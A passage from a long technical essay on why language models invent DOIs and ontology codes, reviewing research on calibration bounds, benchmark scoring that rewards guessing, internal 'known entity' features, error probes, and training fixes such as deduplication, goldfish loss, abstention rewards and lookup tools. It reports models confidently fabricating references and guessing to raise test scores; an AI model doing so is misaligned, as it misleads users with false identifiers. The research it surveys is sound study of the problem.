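| Near controls | Near controls | Well above controls | A trace too weak to produce the digits |
| Near controls | Near controls | Near controls | No sign of encoding |

If the first pattern were common, better prompts and more thinking could correct many wrong DOIs. If the last one were the most common, as the email results suggest for rare strings, the model would have nothing to recall and would need to look up the DOI.

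## Why models answer instead of leaving the identifier out

A model that hasn't stored a paper's DOI could leave it out or answer "I don't know", but it often writes one anyway. Part of the reason is that a model that predicts text well has to give some probability to statements it has never seen, and it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. Later training can teach a model to abstain, but most tests of language models reward guessing. Models carry some information about which facts they can recall, but a familiar author or title can make them answer even when they can't recall the identifier.

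### Why good prediction produces false statements

Developers first train a base model to predict text and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on how often a base model makes false statements. Their argument has five premises:

1. The training documents are independent samples from a fixed body of text, and each contains at most one arbitrary fact.
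2. All of these facts are true.
3. Among statements of the same kind, false ones vastly outnumber true ones.
4. The training data gives no hint as to which unseen statements are true, so all of them are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency.
5. The model is calibrated, or close to it.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in the sense used here, if the statements it writes with a given probability appear in real text with that same probability, on average. For example, if a model writes each of 1,000 statements with a probability of one in a million, those statements should together make up about 0.1% of real text.

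The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the same source contains a true statement that is missing from the training data. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates it as the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once. If 20 of every 100 training documents contain a fact found in no other training document, about 20 of the next 100 documents will contain a new fact.

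A calibrated model has to give unseen statements roughly that much probability in total. It can't tell which of them are true, and almost all are false, so almost all of this probability goes to false statements. With probability at least 1 − ε, the result is

rate of false statements ≥ M − miscalibration − 3e⁻ˢ/ε − √(6 ln(6/ε) / n)

Here *M* is the estimate of the missing mass, *n* is the number of training documents, and e⁻ˢ is the largest possible ratio of true to false statements. The last two terms are tiny when there are many false statements and the training set is large.

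### The singleton rate for DOIs

This first bound covers text that a model writes without a prompt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it to questions and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. In their model of arbitrary facts, each question has one correct answer, which chance picks from a set of possible ones. The training data either gives that answer or abstains. The singleton rate *sr* is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples *N*. With probability at least 99%, the base model's error rate satisfies

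error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

*E* is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single cutoff, 1/*E*. It is the difference between the share of the model's answers with a probability above that cutoff and the share of training answers above it.

Ordinary training should keep δ small. If a model gave its favored answers too much total probability, scaling all those probabilities down by the same factor would improve its predictions, so training pushes the model to do that.

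The proof compares writing an answer with judging one. Suppose someone mixes correct answers with an equal number of random wrong ones and uses the model to sort them, accepting an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when writing answers is at least about twice its error rate when sorting them. For DOIs absent from the training data, the sorting is no better than chance and is wrong half the time, so nearly all of the DOIs that the model writes for those papers will be wrong.

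Suppose that 20% of the training examples about DOIs concern papers whose DOI appears only once, and that each question has 2,500 plausible answers. Then *sr* is 0.20 and 2/*E* is 0.0008. The third term depends on the number of examples:

| Training examples about DOIs | Third term | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.118 | 8.1% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.5% |
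| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.7% |

A base model is therefore likely to get at least about 20% of such questions wrong if the training set is very large and the model is well calibrated. If the training set has fewer than about 300,000 examples, the formula gives no useful bound.

The 20% is a share of training examples, not of papers. Suppose 200 papers' DOIs each appear once in the data and another 800 papers' DOIs each appear ten times. A fifth of the papers are singletons, but they account for only 200 of 8,200 examples, so the singleton rate is 2.4%. The informal example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, in which 20% of "birthday facts" appear once, is easy to misread as a share of distinct facts.

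The theorem also doesn't imply that the model forgets the DOIs it saw once. It uses singletons to estimate how many questions have no answer in the training data. A calibrated model could remember every DOI in its training data, guess the rest, and have an error rate close to the bound. Real models also fail to learn many of the identifiers they see, which adds errors that the theorem doesn't cover.

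### Where the bound doesn't apply

Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that all language models must make things up. A system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text. The bound therefore describes base models, and later training can move a model away from it. For example, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

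The bound also doesn't cover repeated facts. Kalai and Vempala give references as an example, because even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several indexes. They conclude that there is no statistical need for a model to invent titles. Their argument applies less to DOIs, which many of those pages leave out, and still less to ontology codes, which hardly ever appear in print. The bound also excludes parts of an identifier that follow a rule, such as a publisher's prefix or a check digit, because a model can learn the rule.

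A model can get facts wrong even when the bound allows it to get them right. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters on facts from Google's Knowledge Graph, with each fact appearing once per pass through the data. On the smallest dataset, about 6.5 million facts, the largest model still got about 5% of its training facts wrong after up to 200 passes. Setting the temperature to zero reduced this to about 1.5%. Models needed at least 20 passes to get close to their lowest error rate, far more than developers normally use. On facts outside the training data, every model was wrong at least half the time.

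In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) asked whether a model could avoid false statements by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to unseen statements, meaning those that aren't in its training data. Let *K* be the largest possible number of true statements and *U* the number of unseen statements. A model that gives any probability to unseen statements will, with probability at least 1 − K/U, give some of it to a false one.

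They also derive an error rate. If there are at most 10,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, and a model assigns 10% of its probability to unseen statements, there is at least a 90% chance that 9% or more of its output is false. This calculation doesn't depend on calibration, so a badly calibrated model that still produces new statements has the same problem.

A statement about an identifier pairs an item with a code, so attaching a real DOI to the wrong item creates a new, false statement, just as inventing a DOI does. In this framework, a model can avoid such errors only by repeating pairings from its training data or by abstaining.

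Das and Srivastava's result drops the 2024 bound's assumption that unseen statements have the same expected frequency. But their formula divides the missing mass by *K* + 1 to get an error rate, so with millions of true facts the minimum error rate is practically zero. Their experiment also had little to do with identifiers. They trained very simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the share of new sentences closely tracked the share that judges rejected, but the judges only decided whether a sentence could be a review.

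### Tests that reward a guess

Later training could in principle solve the problem by teaching models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may give partial credit, but possibly less than it gives to a fair answer containing made-up details.

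Suppose two models can each recall 40 out of 100 DOIs and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first abstains on the other 60 and scores 40. The second guesses, and on average it scores 46 and produces 54 wrong DOIs. A developer who chooses between them by score will choose the second. Even a guess at an ontology code with a one-in-a-million chance of being right has a higher expected score than leaving the code out.

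Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold *t*, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*.

| Stated threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score, 10% guess | Expected score, 80% guess |
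|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.80 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.60 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 9 | −8.00 | −1.00 |

(The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

If each wrong answer loses one point, the model that abstained on 60 DOIs scores 40, while the one that guessed scores −8. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because under right-or-wrong marking, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

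The argument shows that test scores favor guessing, but not how much of the guessing they cause. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model under different scoring rules and compare the results. Asking a model to answer only if it knows is not enough by itself to prevent guessing. In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday with that instruction and gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

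A request can also leave models little room to abstain. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, none of the ten models gave citations without being asked. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, from April 2026, nine open models had to fill in a form for 5, 10 or 15 references, with a DOI field for each. They returned about as many references as requested. When the request rose from 5 references to 15, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B's share of correct DOIs fell from 33.3% to 20.2%. The model kept filling in the form after it had used up the references it could recall best.

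### A familiar name and an unknown answer

To abstain at the right time, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many separate features. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classified an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got all of them wrong.

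Across all four categories, some features activated almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activated a known-name feature, while "Turquoise Submarine" activated an unknown-name feature. Features in the middle layers separated known from unknown names best.

The researchers then changed the features' strength while the model answered 100 questions about unknown items. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model decline to answer nearly every time, and removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. The model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but it invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-name feature. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

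Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before any chat training. Google trained the chat version partly on examples that encourage it to decline to answer, and this training apparently used a signal that the base model already had.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In conversations, a group of "can't answer" features was active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed it. When the researchers asked for a paper by Josh Batson, the model replied that it couldn't name one with confidence. But for Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that he didn't co-write.

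Karpathy's name weakly activated the features for known names and answers, even though the model couldn't correctly name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined to answer. This is good evidence about that one answer, but the method captures only part of what happens inside the model. For example, strengthening the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make it decline a question about Michael Jordan.

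None of these experiments asked for an identifier, but identifiers seem especially prone to this problem because an item's name is often far more common in text than its code. A model could recognize "ataxia" and therefore answer, even if it hasn't learned the code HP:0001251. The same could happen with a famous paper whose DOI rarely appears next to its title.

The format of an identifier makes it harder for a model to abstain partway through. By the time the model reaches the digits it can't recall, it has already written a correct prefix, and DOIs in ordinary text almost never break off after `10.1016/`. Models also tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. In an example from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), GPT-4 wrongly stated that 9677 isn't prime and then justified this with the false equation 13 × 745 = 9677. When asked separately, it correctly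 answered that 13 isn't a factor of 9677.

### Checking references by asking again

Repeated questions might expose invented references if a model can spot its own errors in a separate conversation. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics and searched for each title on Bing. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 66.2%.

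The researchers then tested two ways of checking a title without a search:

- Direct questions asked ten times whether the title exists. The score was the share of "yes" answers.
- Indirect questions asked three times, in separate conversations, who wrote it. The same model then estimated how much the lists of authors overlapped.

They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. Guessing gives 0.5. For GPT-4, the best direct question reached 0.887 and the indirect questions reached 0.878, so each scored the invented title higher in about one pair in eight. Combining the two methods worked best for every model, but neither method was effective for the smaller Llama 2 models.

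Familiar titles caused some of the failures. GPT-4 invented a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making". Asked three times for its authors, it named Hillier and Lieberman each time because it was recalling their real book, "Introduction to Operations Research". In the opposite error, a model named a real paper but couldn't recall its authors.

Agrawal and colleagues didn't ask for DOIs, but asking for the same DOI repeatedly should expose many invented ones, because random guesses at an item number would rarely agree. Similarly, ontology codes were more often right when the model gave the same answer each time. However, a model that has memorized the DOI of a similar paper may give that wrong DOI every time.

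Newer models show a similar pattern. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (March 2026) reports that references a model gave at least twice for the same prompt were real 88.9% of the time, and those that at least three models gave were real 95.6% of the time. Keeping only such references probably favors famous works, which models name most often, and would discard many correct references to obscure ones. It also tests only whether the work exists, so the identifier could still be wrong.

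### Reading errors from internal states

A faster method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state as the model writes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect made-up names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe reached an AUC of 0.87, and 0.90 when they also trained small additions to the model. A version of semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, reached 0.71.

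Claude Sonnet 4 with web search produced the labels for training and testing, and they were imperfect. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50, and in a separate test with planted errors, the labeling process wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. The AUC also combines all kinds of details, so the probe could do better or worse on identifiers.

Probes trained on one model also detected errors in other models' text, so they must pick up more than the writing model's own uncertainty. The reading model may encode the facts, or invented details may look different from real ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* offers some support for the second explanation. A classifier given only the text of a reference reached an AUC of 0.834 on references from models left out of its training.

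*Where Fake Citations Are Made* tested DOIs separately, in Qwen2.5-32B. Probes trained to detect wrong DOIs reached an AUC of about 0.88. They read the model's state at the DOI's tokens, so they detect an error while the model is writing the DOI or afterward, too late to prevent it from attempting one.

When asked for 15 references at a time, the model got 53.5% of its DOIs right but only 40.2% of its titles. The checking procedure looked up the DOI first, so it may have labeled some real DOIs correct even though they belonged to other papers. If so, the probe partly measures whether a DOI exists and could miss real DOIs attached to the wrong paper.

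Probes trained on one part of a reference performed close to chance on the others, with AUCs between 0.46 and 0.59. Evidence that the model has the right authors is therefore little help in judging whether it has the right DOI. This is consistent with a model recognizing a paper without knowing its identifier, but the probes could also have failed to transfer because names differ from strings of digits.

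Better models may make the remaining errors harder to find. Hron and colleagues trained detectors on their knowledge-graph models and found that larger detectors worked better, but errors from larger models were harder to detect. Their measure combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong answers that are flagged. Precision tends to fall as errors become rarer, even if the detector separates right and wrong answers equally well, so some of the decline reflects the larger models' lower error rates. The same effect occurs when checking references. If a detector catches 80% of wrong DOIs and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones, 89% of its warnings are correct when half the DOIs are wrong, but only 30% when one in 20 is.

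## Training changes and their trade-offs

A detector can flag a wrong identifier only after a model has written it. Developers can try to prevent these errors by training the model to memorize more identifiers, omit those it doesn't know, or look them up. Researchers have tested most of these changes on ordinary facts or prose passages and only rarely on identifiers, so much of what this section says about DOIs and ontology codes is inference.

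### Adding copies

A model usually fails to recall an arbitrary identifier because its training data paired the name and the identifier too few times. Adding copies should help, but the first few may make very little difference. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes attempts to extract email addresses from the Enron collection, grouped by how often each address occurred in the training data. Over 63 runs, the researchers recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once (about 1 in 600) and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times (about 1 in 4). The recovery rate hardly changed up to 13 occurrences, then rose steeply.

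Those counts come from real emails, where frequent addresses may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as always appearing in the same signature. The experiment in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) avoids this problem. The researchers sorted book excerpts into 12 groups of similar difficulty and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 103 billion tokens, with each group's excerpts appearing a set number of times, from 1 to 128. With ordinary left-to-right training, extraction rose with the logarithm of the number of copies and then leveled off.

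Extra copies of a passage can also strengthen the link between an identifier and the text before it, instead of its link to the person's name. The *Hubble* models were trained on invented biographies that each ended with a UUID. The models could produce the UUID when given all the text before it, but never when given only the person's name, which they followed with a generic statement. They could produce email addresses from the same biographies with every kind of prompt. A user who wants an identifier supplies a name, so training on a hundred copies of one boilerplate passage may not help much.

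Inserting these texts seems to do little harm to general ability at this scale. They made up 0.08% of the smaller training set, and Wei and colleagues found no decline on standard benchmarks. They cite earlier research in which performance could fall significantly once repeated text exceeded 3% of the data. A commercial model would probably need more copies of each text than the experimental models did, because a larger training set dilutes each text.

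### Varying the wording and the request

Wei and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini reword the biographies to make recall less dependent on one passage, and used a program to check that every version kept all the details. The rewording helped the 8-billion-parameter model with name-only prompts, but lowered its accuracy from 100% to 89% on the easiest test, in which it saw the rest of the biography and chose the missing detail from a list. The 1-billion-parameter model couldn't write any of the details after training on reworded text. These results pool several kinds of details, so they don't show that rewording makes a UUID easier to recall.

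Training longer on the same statement of a fact doesn't substitute for training on varied examples. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught Qwen3-4B new facts by repeating one statement of each. Going from 24 to 192 training steps didn't improve its answers to questions that required applying a fact or combining it with another, but training on 24 varied examples that recalled or restated the fact did.

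Producing an identifier is a simpler task, since the model only has to recite it, but even recitation can depend on the form of the request. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports on a model that had learned facts as plain sentences and completed such sentences correctly 99.7% of the time. It got none right when the request took the form of a list, and 2.4% right when the sentence ended in a colon. Adding one fixed direction to the model's internal state raised these scores to 92.1% and 98.3%, which shows that the model already had the knowledge. For list requests about capital cities, a direction derived from a different kind of fact worked almost as well (91.0%).

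The facts in that test included capitals and birth years, so the result may not carry over to strings of digits. If it does, it is important for DOIs, because they mostly appear after "doi:" or a web address in reference lists, but people ask for them in questions. The transfer between kinds of facts also suggests that training on a modest number of examples written as questions might help a model recall many DOIs it had learned from bibliographies.

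The proportion of new material in each training step matters too. Kirchenbauer and colleagues first fine-tuned models with invented documents making up either all or half of the training text. The models seemed to start memorizing the documents verbatim right away, without ever getting better at predicting related ones. The researchers then cut the share of invented documents to 5% and filled the rest with ordinary web text.

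Position within the training text may have an even larger effect. Models train on windows of a few thousand tokens. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on each book excerpt 128 times. When the excerpts stood at the start of the window, the overlap between the model's continuations and the originals was 0.965 on a scale from 0 to 1. When about 4,000 tokens of unrelated text came first, the overlap was 0.181, roughly the same as for two unrelated texts. The unrelated text changed from copy to copy, so position wasn't the only difference. Still, reference lists come at the end of long articles, which may be a poor place for a model to learn a DOI. Developers could test this by placing short records of names and identifiers at the start of a window.

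### Identifiers lost in data cleaning

Some identifiers never reach the model because software that extracts plain text from web pages often keeps a link's visible words and drops its address, which is usually stored in the page's code. A bibliography that shows "Full text" as a link then contributes a title with no DOI. Keeping the addresses would add names and identifiers that people have already matched, but it would also make the text longer and less natural.

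Developers remove other identifiers on purpose. *Apertus* (2025) describes open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from the Swiss AI Initiative. Before training, the developers used search patterns to find email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers in the text and replaced them with markers. They exempted mathematics and code, where the patterns often matched harmless strings.

Removing identifiers from training data protects people's privacy, and that protection is worth keeping. Every method in this section that helps a model recall a DOI would also help it recall a phone number. A developer who wants a model to memorize DOIs and ontology codes therefore needs filters that distinguish public identifiers from personal ones, but filters can't always tell which kind a random-looking string is.

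### Deduplication

Developers delete repeated text mainly because it wastes computation and makes models reproduce their training data verbatim. According to *Merlin* (2026), Lee and colleagues showed in 2022 that removing exact repeated passages cut verbatim memorization about tenfold. This method misses near-copies, and *Merlin* cites a later estimate that each near-copy contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy.

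The effect of deduplication on identifiers depends on whether developers remove whole documents or repeated passages. Suppose a DOI appears in 20 different articles, one of which has 50 identical copies online. Removing duplicate documents deletes 49 copies of that article and leaves the DOI in 20 different contexts, which are probably more useful than the extra copies. Removing repeated passages is riskier. Lee and colleagues looked for matching stretches of at least 50 tokens, and a full reference with several authors, a long title and a DOI can easily exceed that. If many articles print the reference in the same style, the procedure could delete it from nearly all of them.

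Neither *Merlin* nor the earlier extraction studies report how deduplication changes accuracy on useful identifiers. Some evidence suggests that deduplication can reduce general ability. When Ghosal and colleagues trained small models on children's stories, models trained on some stories many times predicted new stories better than models trained without the repeated stories.

Ghosal and colleagues propose keeping repeated documents in the training data but confining their memorization to specific neurons. During training, each repeated document activates its own set of neurons, which the developers switch off afterward. On the children's stories, this undid much of the memorization while keeping performance on new text close to that of an ordinarily trained model. But if the repeated documents were ontology records, switching off the neurons would presumably remove the memorized codes too.

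### Losses that skip tokens

The goldfish loss reduces memorization without deleting any text. In ordinary training, the loss penalizes a model for giving a low probability to any token that comes next. The goldfish loss leaves some tokens out:

loss = −(1/|G|) × Σᵢ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

*Gᵢ* is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens included in the loss. A hash function turns the *h* tokens before each position into a pseudo-random number, which determines whether the token there is skipped. On average, one token in *k* is skipped. Because the same text always produces the same number, the same tokens are skipped in every copy of a passage, and further copies don't add them to the loss.

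The method works very well on passages. The *Apertus* developers skipped 2% of tokens, and their models' recall of planted book excerpts stayed at the level of unrelated text even after 128 repetitions. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* compares the goldfish loss with ordinary training in an 8-billion-parameter model. After 128 exposures, most excerpts scored above 0.95 for overlap under ordinary training and below 0.4 under the goldfish loss. Benchmark results with the goldfish loss were comparable or better. *Democratizing AI* (2025) used a much stronger setting, skipping half of all tokens, in models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, and exact recall fell to about the level of text outside the experiment.

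*A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) compares goldfish models that skipped a third, a quarter or one in 32 of their tokens. The models that skipped more tokens memorized less but were worse at predicting text.

None of these four works tests whether the goldfish loss also lowers accuracy on useful identifiers, and no other published work seems to. It might, because nothing else in the text supplies a skipped group of arbitrary digits, whereas the model can usually guess a skipped word of prose from its neighbors. If an ontology code has three tokens of digits, the chance that the loss skips at least one of them in a given context is about 6% (1 − 0.98³) when it skips 2% of all tokens, and 87.5% when it skips 50%.

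If *h* is large enough, a digit skipped in one context can still be trained on in another. *Apertus* used the preceding 50 tokens, which for a DOI would usually include part of the title or the authors' names, so different tokens would be skipped in two bibliographies with different styles. *Democratizing AI* used only 13 tokens. With the token split assumed earlier for the *Lancet* DOI, exactly 13 tokens come before the first arbitrary digits, and they are the same in every DOI of that type that the journal issued in 2026. The hash function would therefore either skip that group of digits in all of those DOIs or keep it in all of them. With half of all tokens skipped, there would be an even chance that the model never trained directly on that group of digits for any of the articles, however often people cited them.

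A developer could avoid this by exempting strings that match the pattern of a DOI or an ontology code. The exemption would be easy to write, but it would have the same difficulty with personal identifiers as the cleaning filters do.

### Deliberate miscalibration

Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on false statements subtracts miscalibration, so certain kinds of miscalibration could in theory let a model make fewer false statements. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested this by repeating selected training examples. Repetition makes the model overconfident about those examples. When it writes freely, it then draws more often on facts it has learned well and less often on uncertain ones, where true and false statements look alike.

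Researchers first trained very simple word-pair models on film records with fields such as actor, director and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%. Giving extra weight to 312 of the 5,000 training records halved that rate in some cases.

For their main experiment, researchers generated 10,000 invented biographies with seven details each and fine-tuned four older language models on them. In one training set, about 28% of the facts appeared once. When they repeated a random 5% of that set's examples ten times near the end of fine-tuning, the rate of false statements from T5-Small, a model with about 60 million parameters, fell by roughly 40%.

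After the repetition, T5-Small's accuracy at completing prompts such as "[name]'s birthday is" stopped improving but did not fall. With ordinary training, this accuracy kept rising slightly, while the rate of false statements in free writing stayed high. The configurations that Miao and Kearns recommend also need about 1.5 times as much computation.

The effect was much smaller in models built like today's chatbots. Two GPT-2 models made 8 to 10% fewer false statements when the repetition came at the start of fine-tuning, and more false statements when it came at the end. The paper's conclusion recommends repetition in the final stage but doesn't mention this exception. Repeating examples at both stages didn't help any of the models.

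For identifiers, it matters most whether a model is writing freely or answering a direct question. Miao and Kearns warn that their method may push a model toward the facts it has seen repeated. A model asked to name some papers could then make fewer errors by naming the repeated ones, but this doesn't help someone who asks for the DOI of a particular article unless that article was one of them. They suggest repeating facts that appear only once, which would add exposure where a model needs it, but they didn't test this. Repeating those facts also wouldn't reduce the number of identifiers missing from the training data.

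### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

Adding identifiers after the main training seems simpler than changing the original data, but it can teach the model to guess. When a model is trained to answer with a DOI it has never learned, it learns the DOI but also learns to write digits it has no basis for.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on factual questions, varying the share that the model couldn't already answer. The model learned the unknown answers more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it began to give wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly, and the harm grew in proportion to the number of unknown examples it had learned. Stopping training before the model had learned most of them avoided much of the harm.

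Later research supports the finding and narrows it. Miao and Kearns cite experiments from 2025 in which errors spiked as models learned new facts. They also cite *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang and colleagues, 2024), which found that models respond to unfamiliar questions in the way the unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data were answered. A model invents confident answers if those examples had confident answers, but responds "I don't know" if that was the answer in the examples. The danger thus comes from the responses that developers pair with unfamiliar questions, which they can change.

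Fine-tuning on a whole list of ontology codes, as Pericharla and colleagues did with small samples, may make a model less likely to decline to answer when it lacks the right code, because every training example is answered with a code. Their accuracy figures don't measure this risk. Adding invented terms with the answer "no such code" to the training data could reduce it, but that also needs testing.

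### Rewarding abstention

Developers can train a model to abstain by asking it each training question several times, checking the answers, and changing the target answer to "I don't know" for the questions it usually gets wrong. They have to do this separately for each model because the right response depends on what that model has stored. They can also use reinforcement learning, scoring the model's own answers and giving a wrong answer a lower reward than an abstention.

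*TruthRL* (2025) compared the usual right-or-wrong reward with such a reward, which scored correct answers, abstentions and false answers separately. The separate scoring reduced false answers by 28.9% across four sets of factual questions. This is evidence that the grading rule itself causes some of the guessing, and it is more direct than any evidence benchmark scores can provide.

OpenAI published a larger difference in 2025, in a blog post about Kalai and colleagues' paper. The company compared two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA:

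| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The newer model made about a third as many errors and lost only two percentage points of accuracy. The models differ in more than their treatment of uncertainty, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to abstention training. The table also doesn't show how many abstentions were false refusals, where the model could have answered correctly. Counting those would require making the model answer the questions it had declined.

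Some false refusals are unavoidable as long as the internal signs of an error are imperfect. The detector in the earlier example catches 80% of wrong DOIs and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. Suppose a model abstained whenever this detector flagged a DOI. Out of 100 DOIs, half of them correct, the user would get 45 correct and 10 wrong ones, and the model would withhold 40 wrong and 5 correct ones. For most people this is a good trade, since a missing DOI takes one search to find and a wrong one may end up in print.

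Training a model to abstain more often may also fail to stop it from making up identifiers, because a familiar author or disease can make it answer even if it has never learned the correct one. Training examples should therefore include well-known items with rare identifiers and reward partial answers, such as a reference that gives the authors, title and journal but omits the DOI.

### Training a model to name its sources

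Developers can attach an identifier to each training document and teach the model to cite it with any fact from that document. This addresses the weak link between content and identifier. It would also let readers check where an answer came from.

*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) tested the idea on short invented documents, each giving facts about several people, such as where they worked and studied. Placing the identifier only at the end of each document taught the model to predict it from the full text, but this didn't generalize to questions about a single fact. In another version, the model answered, then wrote out the rest of the document before giving the identifier, which recreated the text that had preceded the identifier in training. The trade-off is a longer answer that recites training text.

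*Cite Pretrain* (2025) extends the approach to continued training on larger collections. Its simplest method, passive indexing, appends an identifier to every 768-token chunk. Active indexing instead adds synthetic text that links sources to facts and facts to sources, which should counter the reversal curse. The fact-to-source part alone added 1.47 billion tokens. This extra training happens only once, and the trained model needs no search or extra computation when it answers.

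These methods connect facts to documents that the developers have labeled, so they can't supply the DOI of a paper outside that collection. A model that has learned to cite a source for everything could well cite one for an answer it made up, so developers would also have to train it on questions whose answers aren't in any document.

### Training a model to look identifiers up

A model can also learn to write a search query instead of the identifier. During fine-tuning, developers show it examples of calling a search tool and copying the result, or reward it when a search leads to a correct answer. The model then doesn't have to store the identifier's arbitrary digits in its parameters.

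Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, inserted database queries and the returned values into the pre-training text and left the values out of the loss. The model learned when and how to query the database, but training did not reward it for memorizing the values. Like the goldfish loss, this method excludes some tokens from the loss, but it selects exactly those that a database can supply. Without the database, such a model recalls fewer facts than an ordinary one.

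Training models to use a search tool could help far more than repetition or abstention has, since a search tool almost eliminated Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong phenotype codes. The training has to make models use the tool even when an item seems familiar, because GPT-5 skipped the search for some well-known papers and got some of their details wrong.

### Which identifiers are worth storing

Even when a lookup tool exists, stored identifiers might help if the model has no network access or the user is in a hurry. Whether storing them is practical depends mainly on how many there are. The estimates below assume that each identifier appears with its term or reference 1,000 times in training, the number of exposures at which Allen-Zhu and Li's small models stored 2 bits per parameter. They also assume 20 tokens for a term and its code and 60 for a reference with its DOI, and compare the total with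 the 15 trillion tokens used to train the Apertus models.

| Collection | Pairs | Tokens for 1,000 exposures | Share of 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Phenotype Ontology | 18,988 | 380 million | 0.003% |
| Gene Ontology | 42,854 | 860 million | 0.006% |
| DOIs of journal articles | 100 million | 6 trillion | 40% |

Both ontologies would fit easily, but the DOIs would not. Even 100 exposures to each DOI would take up 4% of the training data, and earlier research found that repetition could do serious harm above 3%. A developer could include the DOIs of the 100,000 most cited papers using about 6 billion tokens, or 0.04% of the data, but any search finds those papers immediately.

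If the ontology's editors retire a code, it stays in the model's parameters until the next training run. Repetition also can't teach the model identifiers issued after its training data ends, so it doesn't help with the newest papers, for which models already do worst.

Models are best trained to memorize small, stable and frequently used sets of identifiers, such as common phenotype codes, and the parts of identifiers that follow a rule. For DOIs, URLs and most case citations, it is better to train models on titles, authors and case names. People mention these far more often than the identifiers, and a model needs them to write a query that finds the right record.

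## Decoding limits, lookup and checking

A model that finds the right record still has to copy the identifier into its answer unchanged. Other methods don't use a search and instead change how software picks tokens from the model's probabilities. These methods help only if the model already gives the right string a fairly high probability, whereas a lookup can supply digits that the model never learned.

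### What a lower temperature can do

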